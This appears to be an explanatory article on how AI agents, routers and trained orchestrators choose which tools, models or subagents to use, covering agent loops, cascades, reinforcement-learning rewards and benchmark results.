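# Can AI agents choose which other agents and tools to use without a human fixing the order?

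## What would it mean for an agent to choose without a fixed human order?

A language model is a neural network trained to produce text. That text can include instructions to other programs, which let the model search the web, run code, edit files or hand part of a job to another language model. An AI agent is a language model that does this in a loop, using the result of each action to decide what to do next. Many AI systems now combine several agents and tools on one task, so a person or a program has to decide which of them does what, and when. In a fixed workflow, people write the sequence in advance and it stays the same for every task. In other systems, a model chooses the sequence as it works, and two similar requests can lead to quite different sequences.

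An agent can have more or less freedom to choose, because choosing involves several separate decisions, and people can make some of them and leave the rest to the model. Even a model that makes all of them works within limits that people set.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model, called the harness, sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of tools. The model then writes either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for example to run a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without asking for a tool. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

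Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, part of the documentation for the coding agent Claude Code, gives an example in which the model is asked to fix the failing tests in one file. The model runs the tests before reading the code, though nobody specified that order, and gets three failures. It then reads the file and its tests, edits the file and runs the tests again, and they pass. Its fourth reply is plain text reporting the fix, which ends the loop.

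The model receives only a short description of each tool, which gives its name, its purpose and its parameters (the inputs it needs). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, gives an example with three tools for looking up films.

| Name | Purpose | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| search_movies | Finds films by title and returns their ID numbers | A search phrase |
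| get_movie_details | Returns the cast, running time and plot | A film's ID |
| get_showtimes | Returns showtimes for a place and date | A film's ID, a ZIP code and, optionally, a date |

The showtimes tool needs an ID, and only the search tool turns a title into an ID. A model looking up when *Star Wars* is playing nearby must therefore search first, even without an instruction to do so. Tool designers thus have some influence over the order even when nobody scripts it. The wording of a tool's name and description also affects the model's choice. In one of Bolin's examples, a weather tool has a name ending in "get-forecast" but is described as providing weather alerts for a US state. A model looking up tomorrow's temperature has to decide whether the tool is suitable using only that wording and the fact that it takes a latitude and longitude.

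The same list can include other agents. Claude Code, for example, has a tool that starts a subagent, a helper with its own instructions and working memory. The model delegates to a subagent the same way it opens a file, by writing the tool's name and filling in its parameters.

### Five decisions

An orchestrator is a model that divides a task, assigns the parts and combines the results. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how researchers train teams of agents, splits an orchestrator's work into five decisions.

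1. When to start a helper. At any point the orchestrator can start one or carry on alone, and starting one commits the system to the cost of running it. It is hard to tell afterwards whether the helper was necessary, because the run without it never took place.
2. Whom to delegate to. The candidates are the helpers already at work, or a new one with a particular role.
3. How to communicate. This covers what the messages contain, how long they are and what form they take.
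4. How to combine the results. The orchestrator might summarise what came back, take a vote or merge the pieces. Summaries lose information, and Zhang found no method that keeps track of how uncertain each helper's claims are.
5. When to stop.

Stopping is the only one of these decisions that no method explicitly trains in the works Zhang collected up to 4 May 2026. Runs end when an outside check confirms the right answer or when they reach a fixed number of steps. A model can still decide to stop without being trained specifically to do so, as it does in the agent loop when it ends the run by answering. But Zhang found no training that weighs the likely gain from one more step against the resources it would use. Zhang hand-picked the 84 works, so such a method may well exist outside the collection.

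### One task, three designs

Suppose a system has to write a program that turns Roman numerals into ordinary numbers, and check that the program works. It can use a cheap language model, a stronger and more expensive one, and a tool that runs code.

In a fixed workflow, a person scripts the steps beforehand. The strong model writes the program, the cheap model writes ten tests, the code runner runs them, and any failures go back to the strong model, at most twice. Then the system delivers whatever it has. The models decide how the program works and which numerals to test, but a person has already decided the order of the steps, including what happens after a failed test. Because the steps are fixed, the system would write ten tests even for a program that only prints "hello".

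A router is a component that sends each query to one of several models. Here it reads the request, estimates that Roman numerals are easy and picks the cheap model, which writes the program. The router now decides which model gets the job, but people still decided that there would be no tester and that the job would end with the first answer. If they want a check, they have to put the router inside a workflow, perhaps before the first step in the script above. The decision also moves from people to the router only if a model does the estimating. If a person writes a rule that sends every request under fifty words to the cheap model, the system is a fixed workflow with two branches.

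An orchestrator gets the request and a list of what is available, but no fixed order of steps. It might give the program to the cheap model and ask the strong one to write tests without seeing the code. Suppose one test then fails because it expects the program to reject IIII, and the program returns 4. The orchestrator has to work out which worker is wrong (many clock faces do use IIII), send a correction or make it itself, and judge whether another round of tests is worth paying for. The model now makes all five decisions, including whether to start any workers at all. For a job this small, starting none may be the best plan.

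| Decision | Fixed workflow | Router | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to start a helper | People: a tester every time | People: never | Model: if it seems worth the cost |
| Whom to delegate to | People: named in the script | Router: cheap or strong model | Model: any worker, or none |
| How to communicate | People: the same messages each time | People: the request goes on unchanged | Model: writes each instruction |
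| How to combine results | People: failures go back to the author | People: nothing to combine | Model: judges conflicting results |
| When to stop | People: after two repairs at most | People: after one answer | Model: unless it hits a limit |

Real systems mix these designs. In one common arrangement in Zhang's survey, people fix three roles (a planner, an executor and a critic). This largely settles whom to delegate to, but the planner still decides what to ask for.

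### What people may still fix

An orchestrator that makes all five decisions still works inside other choices, and people can make most of those before the task begins.

- The goal comes from the user's request, together with the developer's standing instructions.
- The agent pool is the set of models and tools on offer. A person usually draws it up, but it can change during a task. Bolin notes that outside servers connected through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to tools and data, can alter their lists of tools in mid-conversation. Claude Code has a tool for finding and loading further tools.
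- Permissions settle which calls actually run. In Anthropic's system the model picks the tools, and the developer can approve some in advance, block others and require a person's consent for the rest.
- A budget caps spending, and a step limit caps the number of rounds. In Anthropic's development kit neither has a limit by default. A limit of two rounds in the example of the failing tests would have ended the run before the model edited anything.
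- The reward, which matters during training, defines what counts as success.

Some of these controls are stricter than others. The spending cap in Anthropic's kit also counts what subagents spend. Once the total reaches the cap, the model can't start any more subagents, and the software stops any still running in the background. A refused permission blocks one tool call but doesn't necessarily end the task. The model receives the refusal as a tool result and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not go on. Controls can also apply to some tools and not others. The sandbox in Codex, which restricts access to files and the network, covers only the command-line tool that Codex supplies, so tools from outside servers have to enforce their own restrictions.

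People also fix the harness (the prompts, the tools and the software that runs them). Zhang points out that when developers train a model for use inside a product, the harness stays the same while the model changes. The harness determines what the model sees and which actions it can take. In practice, training the same model through a different harness would produce a different agent.

### The Contract Net Protocol

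Programs were choosing their collaborators long before language models existed. *The Contract Net* (Smith, 1977) proposed a way to control a group of computers working on one problem, and *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) specified it in detail. The computers, or nodes, form a network with no central controller and no shared memory. A node with a task to hand out has to find an idle node suited to the task. The nodes do this by negotiating contracts, in which the node with the task acts as manager and the node that carries it out acts as contractor.

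The main example is a simulated network that maps vehicle traffic over a large area. Some nodes have sensors but little computing power, while others have computing power and no sensors. The negotiation goes through four steps:

1. Node 25, which needs sensor data, broadcasts a call for proposals, which Smith calls a task announcement. It describes the task briefly, restricts bidding to nodes that have a sensor and are in area A, lists what a bid must contain and sets a deadline.
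2. Node 42 sends a bid with its position and the names and types of its three sensors.
3. Node 25 awards node 42 a contract that covers two of the three.
4. Node 42 does the work and reports the results, either in instalments or all at once.

The sensor nodes and managers choose each other. The nodes rank the announcements they receive by distance and bid to the nearest manager, which minimizes communication problems. The managers pick a set of bidders that covers their area with a suitable variety of sensors. A contractor can also become a manager by splitting its task and announcing the pieces, so a hierarchy forms without anyone planning it in advance. A new node can join by listening for announcements and bidding on them.

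The assignment is therefore open, but people wrote the rules for making it. For each type of task, a user could write procedures for ranking announcements and judging bids. Node 42, for instance, looked for the nearest manager because a person had decided that nearby managers were preferable. The system had defaults for any procedures the user left out. By default, a node with several types of task to choose from bid on the one it had heard about most recently. The protocol specified what kind of information each message should carry, but Smith acknowledged that deciding on the actual content for a given problem remained difficult for the user.

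Smith also let a manager that already knew the right node skip the bidding and send it a contract directly. The node could accept, or refuse and give a reason. A tool call in the agent loop looks a lot like this direct contract, because the model reads the candidates' descriptions and picks one, usually without any bidding.

### Reinforcement learning

When a language model acts as orchestrator, its tendency to call one worker rather than another comes from its training and its prompt, not from a ranking procedure that someone wrote. One way to shape that tendency is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and an algorithm adjusts it towards those that earned a higher reward. Lambert explains the idea with a thermostat that earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. At first it switches the heater on and off at random, but over many trials it settles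 on heating when the room is cold, because that earns more points. An agent's actions are the text and tool calls it writes, and it often receives a single reward at the end of the run.

Several of the systems in later sections, including orchestrators trained to plan a whole division of work, rely on a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares the attempts with one another. Each attempt gets a score, its advantage:

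advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose an orchestrator attempts the Roman numeral job four times, and the reward is 1 if the program passes a hidden set of tests and 0 if it fails. If two attempts pass, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the passing attempts score +1 and the failing ones −1. Training then makes the choices in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely. If both passing attempts happened to start a separate tester, the model becomes more likely to start one next time, even though no person wrote that rule. If only one attempt in four passes, it scores about +1.7, so training reinforces the choices in a rare success more strongly.

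An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to estimate how well the model is doing. GRPO doesn't use this second network, which roughly halves the memory and computing power required for training, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026). That study used GRPO to teach a model with under a billion parameters to use a search tool, and the trained model did far better than the untrained one on seven benchmarks.

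GRPO has three weaknesses that matter for teams of agents. When every attempt at a task earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. According to *RePO* (2025), this happens most with tasks that are much too easy or much too hard. GRPO also needs repeated attempts. Zhang notes that collecting eight per task takes eight times as much computation, and one run by a large team can already involve thousands of steps. Finally, in its basic form, GRPO gives every part of an attempt the same score. If the orchestrator starts a tester for no good reason, that decision gets the same +1 as the correction that fixed the program. Working out which decision deserves the reward is called credit assignment, and it tends to get harder as runs grow longer.

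## How do systems decide which model should answer a query?

A router chooses a model before any model has answered, so it has to predict how well each one would do. For every model in the pool it estimates the chance of a right answer to this particular query, then weighs that chance against the price:

expected net value = (chance of a right answer × value of a right answer) − cost of the call

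The router picks the model with the highest score. People must still decide how much a right answer is worth, either as a sum of money or through a setting that balances accuracy against spending.

Suppose a cheap model costs 1 cent per query and answers 70% correctly, while a strong one costs 10 cents and answers 90% correctly. If a right answer is worth 20 cents, the cheap model's average net value per query is 14 − 1 = 13 cents and the strong model's is 18 − 10 = 8 cents. If a right answer is worth a dollar, the strong model's is 80 cents and the cheap model's is 69. The strong model costs 9 cents more per query and is right 20 percentage points more often, so the two have equal net value when a right answer is worth 9 ÷ 0.20 = 45 cents.

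Choosing by those averages would send every query to the same model, which doesn't require a router. A router is useful only if it can tell queries apart. Say a right answer is worth 30 cents. On an easy query, where the cheap model has a 95% chance of being right and the strong one 97%, the extra two points are worth 0.6 cents, less than the extra 9 cents the strong model costs. On a hard query, where the chances are 20% and 80%, the extra 60 points are worth 18 cents, so the strong model is worth the extra cost.

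A higher price doesn't guarantee a better model. *Near-Optimal Online Deployment and Routing for Streaming LLMs* (2025) lists average scores and costs for some older models on the same set of queries. Claude v1 scored 0.648 at 0.59 cents per query, and Llama 2 70B scored 0.606 at 0.13 cents. If we treat each score as the chance of a right answer, Claude v1 is worth the extra cost over Llama 2 70B only when a right answer is worth more than about 11 cents. Claude v2 was newer and cost slightly more than Claude v1, but scored only 0.512.

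### Cascades

A cascade avoids some of the guesswork by trying the cheap model first. A checker then evaluates the answer, and the query goes to the strong model only if the answer fails.

With the two models above and a perfect checker, every query costs 1 cent for the first attempt, and the 30% that fail cost another 10 cents, so the average is 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4 cents. The success rate depends on whether the models fail on the same queries. If the strong model solves everything the cheap one does, the cascade succeeds 90% of the time, which matches the strong model for less than half the price. If their failures are independent, the strong model solves 90% of the 30% that the cheap one missed, and the total is 70% + 27% = 97%.

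Checkers make mistakes, though. Suppose this one accepts a third of the cheap model's wrong answers, however hard the query. Fewer queries then reach the strong model, so the cascade costs less, but it now does worse than the strong model alone.

| Plan | Average cost | Success if the strong model solves all that the cheap one does | Success if failures are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model only | 1 cent | 70% | 70% |
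| Strong model only | 10 cents | 90% | 90% |
| Cascade, perfect checker | 4 cents | 90% | 97% |
| Cascade, checker misses a third of errors | 3 cents | 83% | 88% |

The opposite mistake, rejecting a right answer, wastes 10 cents each time. Cascades therefore suit tasks with a reliable check, such as writing a program that comes with a set of tests. For an essay or medical advice, the checker's verdict is also a guess. A cascade can also be slow, because the user waits for both models when the first answer fails the check.

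FrugalGPT, by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, is an early and influential cascade for language models. It tries small models first and moves to a larger one when a trained scorer rates the answer too low to keep.

### Training a router

A router can base its estimates on human preferences. People see two models' answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. From these choices, the router learns to estimate how likely a strong model is to win on a new prompt. RouteLLM, which Isaac Ong and colleagues introduced in 2024, works this way with one strong and one weak model. The operator sets a threshold, and the query goes to the strong model when that model's estimated chance of winning is above the threshold. Preferences are useful for open-ended requests with no single right answer, but people can prefer a fluent answer that is wrong.

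Where answers can be graded, developers can instead run every model on every prompt and record which ones succeed. RouterBench, a public dataset from 2024, contains such records. *LLMRank* (2025) describes the version it used as 36,497 prompts with answers from 11 models, and a quality score and cost for each answer. Each prompt is also labeled with the best choice of model, defined as the cheapest of those that scored highest on it. *When is Routing Meaningful?* (2026) uses about 29,000 of the prompts for training and about 3,600 for the final test.

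The simplest way to use such records is to group similar prompts and note which model does best on each group. The router then sends a new query to the best model for the nearest group. It measures similarity using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts, with similar texts getting similar lists.

RouterDC, from Shuhao Chen and colleagues in 2024, learns its own embeddings, which place queries and models in the same space. Training moves each query closer to the models that answered it well and away from those that answered it badly. It also moves similar queries together and dissimilar ones apart, so the method is called dual contrastive learning. RouterDC then sends a new query to the nearest model.

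A newly released model is a problem for all these methods because it has no track record. Trusting the newest model without testing it would have been a mistake with Claude v2, so someone has to run each new model on existing prompts and grade the results. About 400 graded answers are enough to estimate a success rate to within five percentage points, so at 10 cents an answer, estimating the overall average costs about $40. A router that sorts queries into 20 groups needs an estimate for each group, which costs about $800. Simple grouping requires no further work, but a router that has learned a position for each model also has to learn one for the new model.

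### How well routers perform

*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent comparison of routers. It tests nine published routers and one commercial service, OpenRouter, using about 390,000 answers from 33 models on 21 datasets. It compares each router with the best single model, meaning the one with the highest average accuracy across all the datasets, and with an oracle, an imaginary router that picks a model with the right answer whenever one exists.

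In the first of two tests, the routers chose among 20 small models of similar size, and cost didn't count. Different models led in mathematics, code and logic, so choosing between them could improve results. But the leading routers did about equally well, including one called Avengers that only groups similar queries and trains no neural network. Their results were close to those of a rule that sends every query in a dataset to the model with the best average on that dataset. The routers had apparently learned little more than how to tell mathematics from code. Replacing the embedding model with a far smaller one made no significant difference, which fits that explanation.

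The routers did badly on the 410 test queries that at most three of the 20 models answered correctly. Avengers chose a correct model for 24.6% of these queries and EmbedLLM, another leading router, for 23.2%. Choosing at random would have succeeded at most 15% of the time. These queries account for much of the gap between the routers and the oracle. Li and colleagues found that even the oracle gained little from more models once the pool reached a moderate size, and that a small pool of the most accurate models beat a random pool of the same size.

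The second test used 13 leading models with very different prices, and GPT-5 was the most accurate. At best, routers raised average accuracy 4% above GPT-5's, or cut costs by 31.7% with accuracy at least as high. The accuracy gain is relative, so if GPT-5 scored 60%, the router would score 62.4%. Both figures come from choosing each router's best setting after seeing the results, which an operator cannot do in advance. Several routers did not beat GPT-5, and some, including FrugalGPT, struggled to save money without losing accuracy. OpenRouter was 24.7% less accurate than GPT-5, but it chose from a different and much larger pool of models, so the result reflects the pool as well as its choices.

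The strongest router in this test was Avengers-Pro, a version of Avengers that also considers cost. At almost any budget, no other router or single model was both cheaper and more accurate. Yiqun Zhang co-wrote the benchmark and led the work on Avengers-Pro, so an independent repeat would be valuable, and the benchmark's data and code are public. The benchmark also found that simple grouping works as well as more elaborate methods, which is useful to anyone building a router.

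All these results are for familiar kinds of query. Li and colleagues split the same datasets into training and test queries, so a router tested on a mathematics problem had already trained on similar ones. They also left out specialist fields, very long texts and images. A router that mainly recognises a query's subject would probably choose less accurately when the subject is new, but this benchmark doesn't measure by how much.

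Li and colleagues knew of no router that considered accuracy, cost and waiting time together. Two of the models they compared, Qwen3-Thinking and GLM-4.6, had similar accuracy and cost on a test of tool use, but their estimated response times were 262 and 32 seconds, respectively. An operator could change the formula to subtract a penalty for each second of waiting. Waiting time mattered a great deal when OpenAI gave a router to hundreds of millions of people.

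### The GPT-5 router

GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in ChatGPT in August 2025, combined a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), the router based its choice on the type of conversation, how complex the query seemed, whether it needed tools and what the user explicitly asked for. A prompt to "think hard", for example, favoured the reasoning model. The router also learned from users' behaviour, and it sent queries to smaller versions of the models once a user reached a usage limit (*GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*).

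GPT-5's router reportedly malfunctioned on launch day, iAfrica wrote, and some users concluded that the model was worse than its predecessors. OpenAI said it had fixed the fault and brought back an older model, GPT-4o, for paying users. "When routing hits, it feels like magic. When it whiffs, it feels broken," the software entrepreneur Anand Chowdhary told Fortune (2025). Within days OpenAI added a menu with Auto, Fast and Thinking modes. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* described this as a shift away from automatic routing.

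The router got more people to use the reasoning model. Soon after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the share of people using it had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. But on December 11, 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan, who then got the fast model unless they asked for reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, drawing on reporting by WIRED, gives two likely reasons. A person familiar with the matter said the router had reduced the number of daily users, because reasoning could take minutes. Reasoning was also expensive to provide. OpenAI said these users preferred the ordinary chat.

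The formula at the start of this section assumes that whoever gains from a better answer also pays for it. In ChatGPT, the user waited for the answer and benefited from it, while OpenAI paid for the computing and lost out if the user gave up. A router that correctly predicted which model would give a better answer could still have been bad for the company. OpenAI hasn't published figures on how often the router chose well, so the router's removal is weak evidence about how well it predicted.

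OpenAI also used routing for safety, sending conversations with signs of mental distress to the reasoning model, which handled them better. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported that OpenAI ended this for free and Go users along with the rest of their routing, partly on the grounds that the new fast model had improved in such conversations.

Paying users kept automatic switching longer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) show that in June 2026 Plus and Pro users could turn it on or off, and that on September 14 OpenAI retired it for them as well, except for safety purposes. By then a router had less to do, because in August OpenAI had started using one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for both quick answers and deeper reasoning on these plans. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a new slider that lets users set how much thought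 goes into an answer. Free users got a button marked Think.

In ordinary ChatGPT conversations, the user's subscription now largely determines which model answers. From October 2026, most paid plans used GPT-6 Sol, while free and Go users had the smaller GPT-6 Luna. In late November, OpenAI began adding a version of the newer GPT-6.2 Sol to the chat tab, according to Levytam's *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* (2026). Developers who build on OpenAI's models can choose a model themselves, and OpenAI advises them to match it to the workload in *A model guide for the GPT-6 family* (2026).

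Automatic model choice has returned in another part of ChatGPT called Dots, which are personal agents that keep working on a task between conversations. In November 2026, OpenAI said that Dots would pick a model automatically and could use different models for different parts of one task, as reported by Sood (2026) in *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter*. A delay of a few minutes probably matters less when the user isn't waiting at the screen.

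### Mixture of experts

Engineers also use the word "router" for a different component, found inside many language models. In a mixture of experts, some layers of a single neural network contain several parallel parts, called experts. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the router in each of these layers picks a few experts to process it, which takes less computing than using them all. Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral released in 2023, has eight experts in each of these layers and uses two at a time.

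The experts in a mixture-of-experts model train together as parts of that model, and none of them can answer a question alone. The model chooses between them for every token in every mixture-of-experts layer, so a single answer can involve many thousands of choices. The routers in this section usually choose once per query, between complete models that could each answer it. Those models may well be mixtures of experts themselves.

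### Which decisions a router makes

A router decides only whom to delegate to, which is one of the five decisions an orchestrator faces. A cascade also decides, in a limited way, when to stop, because its checker either accepts an answer or sends the query to the next model. People still set the order of the models, including which one comes last.

Neither design divides a task into parts unless people build it into a longer process that does. Cui, Xie and colleagues (2026) criticise routers for this in *Uno-Orchestra*, because a complex task may have parts that suit different models or could run at the same time. In their tests, RouterDC solved 24.5% of tasks that required an agent to use tools over many steps, compared with 48% to 61% in four other areas, such as mathematics and code. GraphRouter, which also picks one model per query, solved 41.7% of the same agent tasks, so picking a single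 model can't explain all of RouterDC's difficulty.

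## Can a model learn which tool or model to call next?

Unlike a router, an agent in a loop chooses again after every result, so if a search finds nothing useful, the agent can try a different search or call a stronger model. But it can only choose among tools it knows about, and some agents now have access to thousands.

### Finding a tool among thousands

In the simplest agent loop, the prompt describes every tool. According to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, an agent connected to five common services, including GitHub and Slack, can use about 55,000 tokens on these descriptions before it does any work. The model also gets worse at picking the right tool once it has more than 30 to 50 to choose from.

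Anthropic's remedy is to let the model search for tools. The developer still supplies every description but marks most of them as deferred, which keeps them out of the prompt. When the model needs a tool it doesn't have, it writes a query in plain language or as a text pattern. By default, the system returns up to five matching tools. It adds their full descriptions to the prompt, and the model can then call them like any others. The company's agent development kit does this by default, according to Anthropic's *tool search*.

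Anthropic found that searching for tools cut the tokens used on them by 85%. In its internal tests with large tool libraries, accuracy rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for the newer Opus 4.5. The stronger model gained less, perhaps because it was already better at handling a long list of tools.

Searching can also miss a relevant tool. A query for "refund" might not match a tool whose description only mentions reversing a charge, and the model would then carry on as if no such tool existed. Telling the model what kinds of tools are available can partly help. The agent in Nous Research's *tool search* does this by listing the domains its tools cover, even when the model has to search for the individual tools.

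Toolformer, a 2023 project by Timo Schick and colleagues at Meta, was an early effort to teach a language model to use tools. The model inserted possible calls to a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools into ordinary text. Toolformer kept a call only if the result made the next words easier to predict, and then trained the model on the text with those calls included, so nobody had to mark the places where a tool would help. But Toolformer could not feed the result of one tool into another.

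ToolLLM, by Yujia Qin and colleagues, covered more than 16,000 real online services and trained a model on example solutions that could involve several calls. A separate program picked a few relevant services for each request, much as tool search does now, but the model didn't write the search query. When Cui and colleagues tested ToolLLM again in 2026, it solved 67.3% of the tasks in ToolBench, a test that Qin and colleagues had built. The best score was 71.6%. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems, ToolLLM solved 4.8%.

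Both systems learned by imitating text that already contained tool calls. With reinforcement learning, a model can also try sequences of tool calls that nobody has shown it, and a developer can reward it for finding cheaper ones.

### Other models as tools

Su, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ToolOrchestra*, used reinforcement learning to train a small orchestrator, Orchestrator-8B, whose tools include other language models, some far more capable than itself. It has 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It can search the web or a local collection of documents, run code and use specialised functions, such as one that looks up a flight's status. It can also call models that specialise in mathematics or code, and general models up to GPT-5. All of these tools and models appear in one list in the same format, and the orchestrator can call them over at most 50 turns.

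To describe each model on the list, Su and colleagues had it attempt ten random training tasks, then had another language model summarise the attempts and their outcomes. The description of Qwen3-32B, for example, lists it as strong in mathematics and biology, uneven in chemistry, and sometimes wrong about the parameters of a function call. Because ten tasks is a very small sample, a model that solves five of them could have a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. During training, the orchestrator can learn from experience to correct for a misleading description, but it has little other information about a new model.

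Training requires many tasks whose results a program can check, and Su and colleagues generated 4,063 of them. They used a language model to create small databases in ten areas, such as travel, medicine and restaurants, along with tools to read and change them. The model then wrote tasks, each with a correct set of calls. The orchestrator succeeds if it leaves the database in the right state, works on all the required entries and mentions certain information during the attempt. It can therefore use a different sequence of calls from the answer key. Su and colleagues also used an existing collection of questions, with GPT-5 judging the answers. They gave the orchestrator a random subset of the tools for each task and varied the prices, so it could not learn that one tool was always the best value.

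### The reward

A wrong answer earns zero, however cheap it was. For a correct answer, the reward is:

reward = (weight on correctness × correctness) + (weight on cost × cheapness) + (weight on speed × speed) + (for each tool, weight on that tool × how often the orchestrator called it)

The weights run from 0 to 1 and represent what the user wants. Before adding the terms, the training program rescales each quantity across the group of attempts at the same task so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

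Suppose the orchestrator attempts a task three times, with a weight of 1 on correctness, 0.5 on cost and 0 on everything else.

| Attempt | Cost | Correctness | Cheapness | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 cents | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.07 |
| Second | 30 cents | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Third | 20 cents | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.34 |

The last column uses the GRPO formula, with an average reward of 0.83 and a standard deviation of 0.62. Training makes the choices in both correct attempts more likely, with a much larger increase for those in the cheaper attempt.

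If all three attempts had been correct, the program would have set the correctness term to zero because it would not have distinguished them. The rewards would then be 0.5, 0 and 0.25, and the advantages 1.22, −1.22 and 0. So training keeps pushing the orchestrator towards cheaper solutions on tasks it always solves, where it would learn nothing from a reward for correctness alone. If all three attempts had failed, it would learn nothing even with the full reward.

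The weights on tools are meant to let users state preferences. Su and colleagues give the example of an employee with confidential files who wants to avoid outside services. The weights are 1 for local search and for two models the company could run on its own servers, and 0 for everything else. A correct attempt then earns more for calling those three tools more often. But no weight can be negative, so an attempt that also sends a confidential file to an outside model loses nothing. An employer who needed the files to stay inside the company would have to remove the outside tools from the pool or refuse permission to use them.

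### What training improved

Su and colleagues tested the orchestrator on three benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam contains very hard academic questions, and they used only those without images. FRAMES has questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and τ²-Bench simulates customer service for airlines, shops and phone companies. The costs below are averages per question over the first two benchmarks.

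| Model in charge | What it could call | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Nothing | 23.4% | 66.3% | – | 6.2 cents |
| GPT-5 | Basic tools | 35.1% | 74.0% | 77.7% | 30.2 cents |
| GPT-5 | Basic tools and models | 21.2% | 57.5% | 62.3% | 17.8 cents |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | Basic tools and models | 30.6% | 68.9% | 72.3% | 27.6 cents |
| Orchestrator-8B | Basic tools and models | 37.1% | 76.3% | 80.2% | 9.2 cents |

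Orchestrator-8B did slightly better than GPT-5 with basic tools, at less than a third of the cost. The last two rows show the effect of training most clearly, because Orchestrator-8B started out as Qwen3-8B and both had the same pool. Training raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam by 6.5 points and cut the cost by two thirds. Much of the saving probably came from using GPT-5 less, as the average fell from 6 calls per task to 1.6.

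GPT-5 did much worse when it could call other models than when it couldn't, because untrained orchestrators tend to favour certain models whether or not those models suit the task.

Orchestrator-8B's lead over GPT-5 on τ²-Bench is less certain than it looks. OpenAI reported 84.2% for GPT-5, which is higher than Orchestrator-8B's score, but Su and colleagues could reproduce only 77.7%. All these results date from 2025, and much stronger models have since come out.

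### Several calls at once

Orchestrator-8B waits for each result before it makes its next choice. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (Yuan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes ParaManager, an orchestrator trained to make up to four calls in each of 12 rounds. Some of its tools are roles, such as a reviewer that looks for mistakes or a solver that writes and runs code. ParaManager chooses the role, the model to play it and the subtask.

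Parallel calls let the orchestrator compare independent answers. In one example, ParaManager had to count the ways to place digits in a grid. A code-writing solver returned 21, while a tool that samples several solutions returned 45. ParaManager identified the error: the code had wrongly banned zeros in the top row. It then sent the disagreement to a reviewer and looked up the relevant formula, and both supported 45. Nobody had scripted the second round of calls, which wouldn't have been necessary if the first two answers had agreed.

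Across eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, general knowledge and code, ParaManager averaged 70.5% when it could make calls in parallel and 66.5% when limited to one call at a time. On the mathematics problems, making calls in parallel used 18% more tokens but cut the average time from 660 seconds to 529.

Yuan and colleagues also tested a much simpler method, which asks one model the same question eight times and takes the most common answer. With GPT-OSS-20B, the best model in the pool, this averaged 66.9%. That is about the same as the serial version of ParaManager and slightly better than Orchestrator-8B, which averaged 66.2% when Yuan and colleagues ran it with their own tools. Voting is easy to set up and requires no training, so an orchestrator should have to beat it.

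After training, ParaManager divided its calls almost equally among its three models, at 34.2%, 33.1% and 32.6%. Yuan and colleagues take this as a sign that it had learned to combine the models' strengths. But choosing at random would also give each model about a third, and one of the three, a coding model, was far weaker than the others at mathematics when working alone. Analyzing which subtasks went to which model would help show whether ParaManager had learned to match them.

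At each turn, the Uno-Orchestra system by Cui and colleagues can either answer a question itself or write a small plan that lists subtasks and their dependencies. For each subtask, it names a worker and a type of action, such as searching the web or running Python code. Independent subtasks run at the same time, and the system can write a new plan once the results come back. Of the 61,201 example solutions it first learned from, about half used a single batch of parallel subtasks, and 30% went one subtask at a time, with each depending on the last result. Another 16% answered directly, and 4% made a new plan after a check failed.

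Uno-Orchestra then went through reinforcement learning on 2,976 harder questions. Its average over 13 benchmarks was 48.1% before training, 61.3% after imitation and 74.5% after ordinary GRPO. Cui and colleagues then improved the credit assignment in two steps. The first compared attempts that began with the same moves, which raised the average to 76.0%. The second also gave each turn its own score, which added only one more percentage point but cut the cost from 17 to 10 cents per query. Much of its benefit seems to have come from discouraging unnecessary calls.

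The final score was 77.0%, 11 points above the best earlier orchestration system in the comparison, at about a twelfth of that system's cost. The gain over a single strong model was much smaller, since Claude Opus working alone scored 74.3% on a slightly different average, but it cost $5.58 per query.

The comparison with earlier orchestrators may overstate Uno-Orchestra's advantage. Cui and colleagues measured 8.9% for ToolOrchestra on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Yuan and colleagues measured 80% for it on the 2024 AIME, with weaker models in the pool. The two sets of problems weren't identical, but a difference that large probably reflects how each team set up ToolOrchestra more than how well it chooses tools and models.

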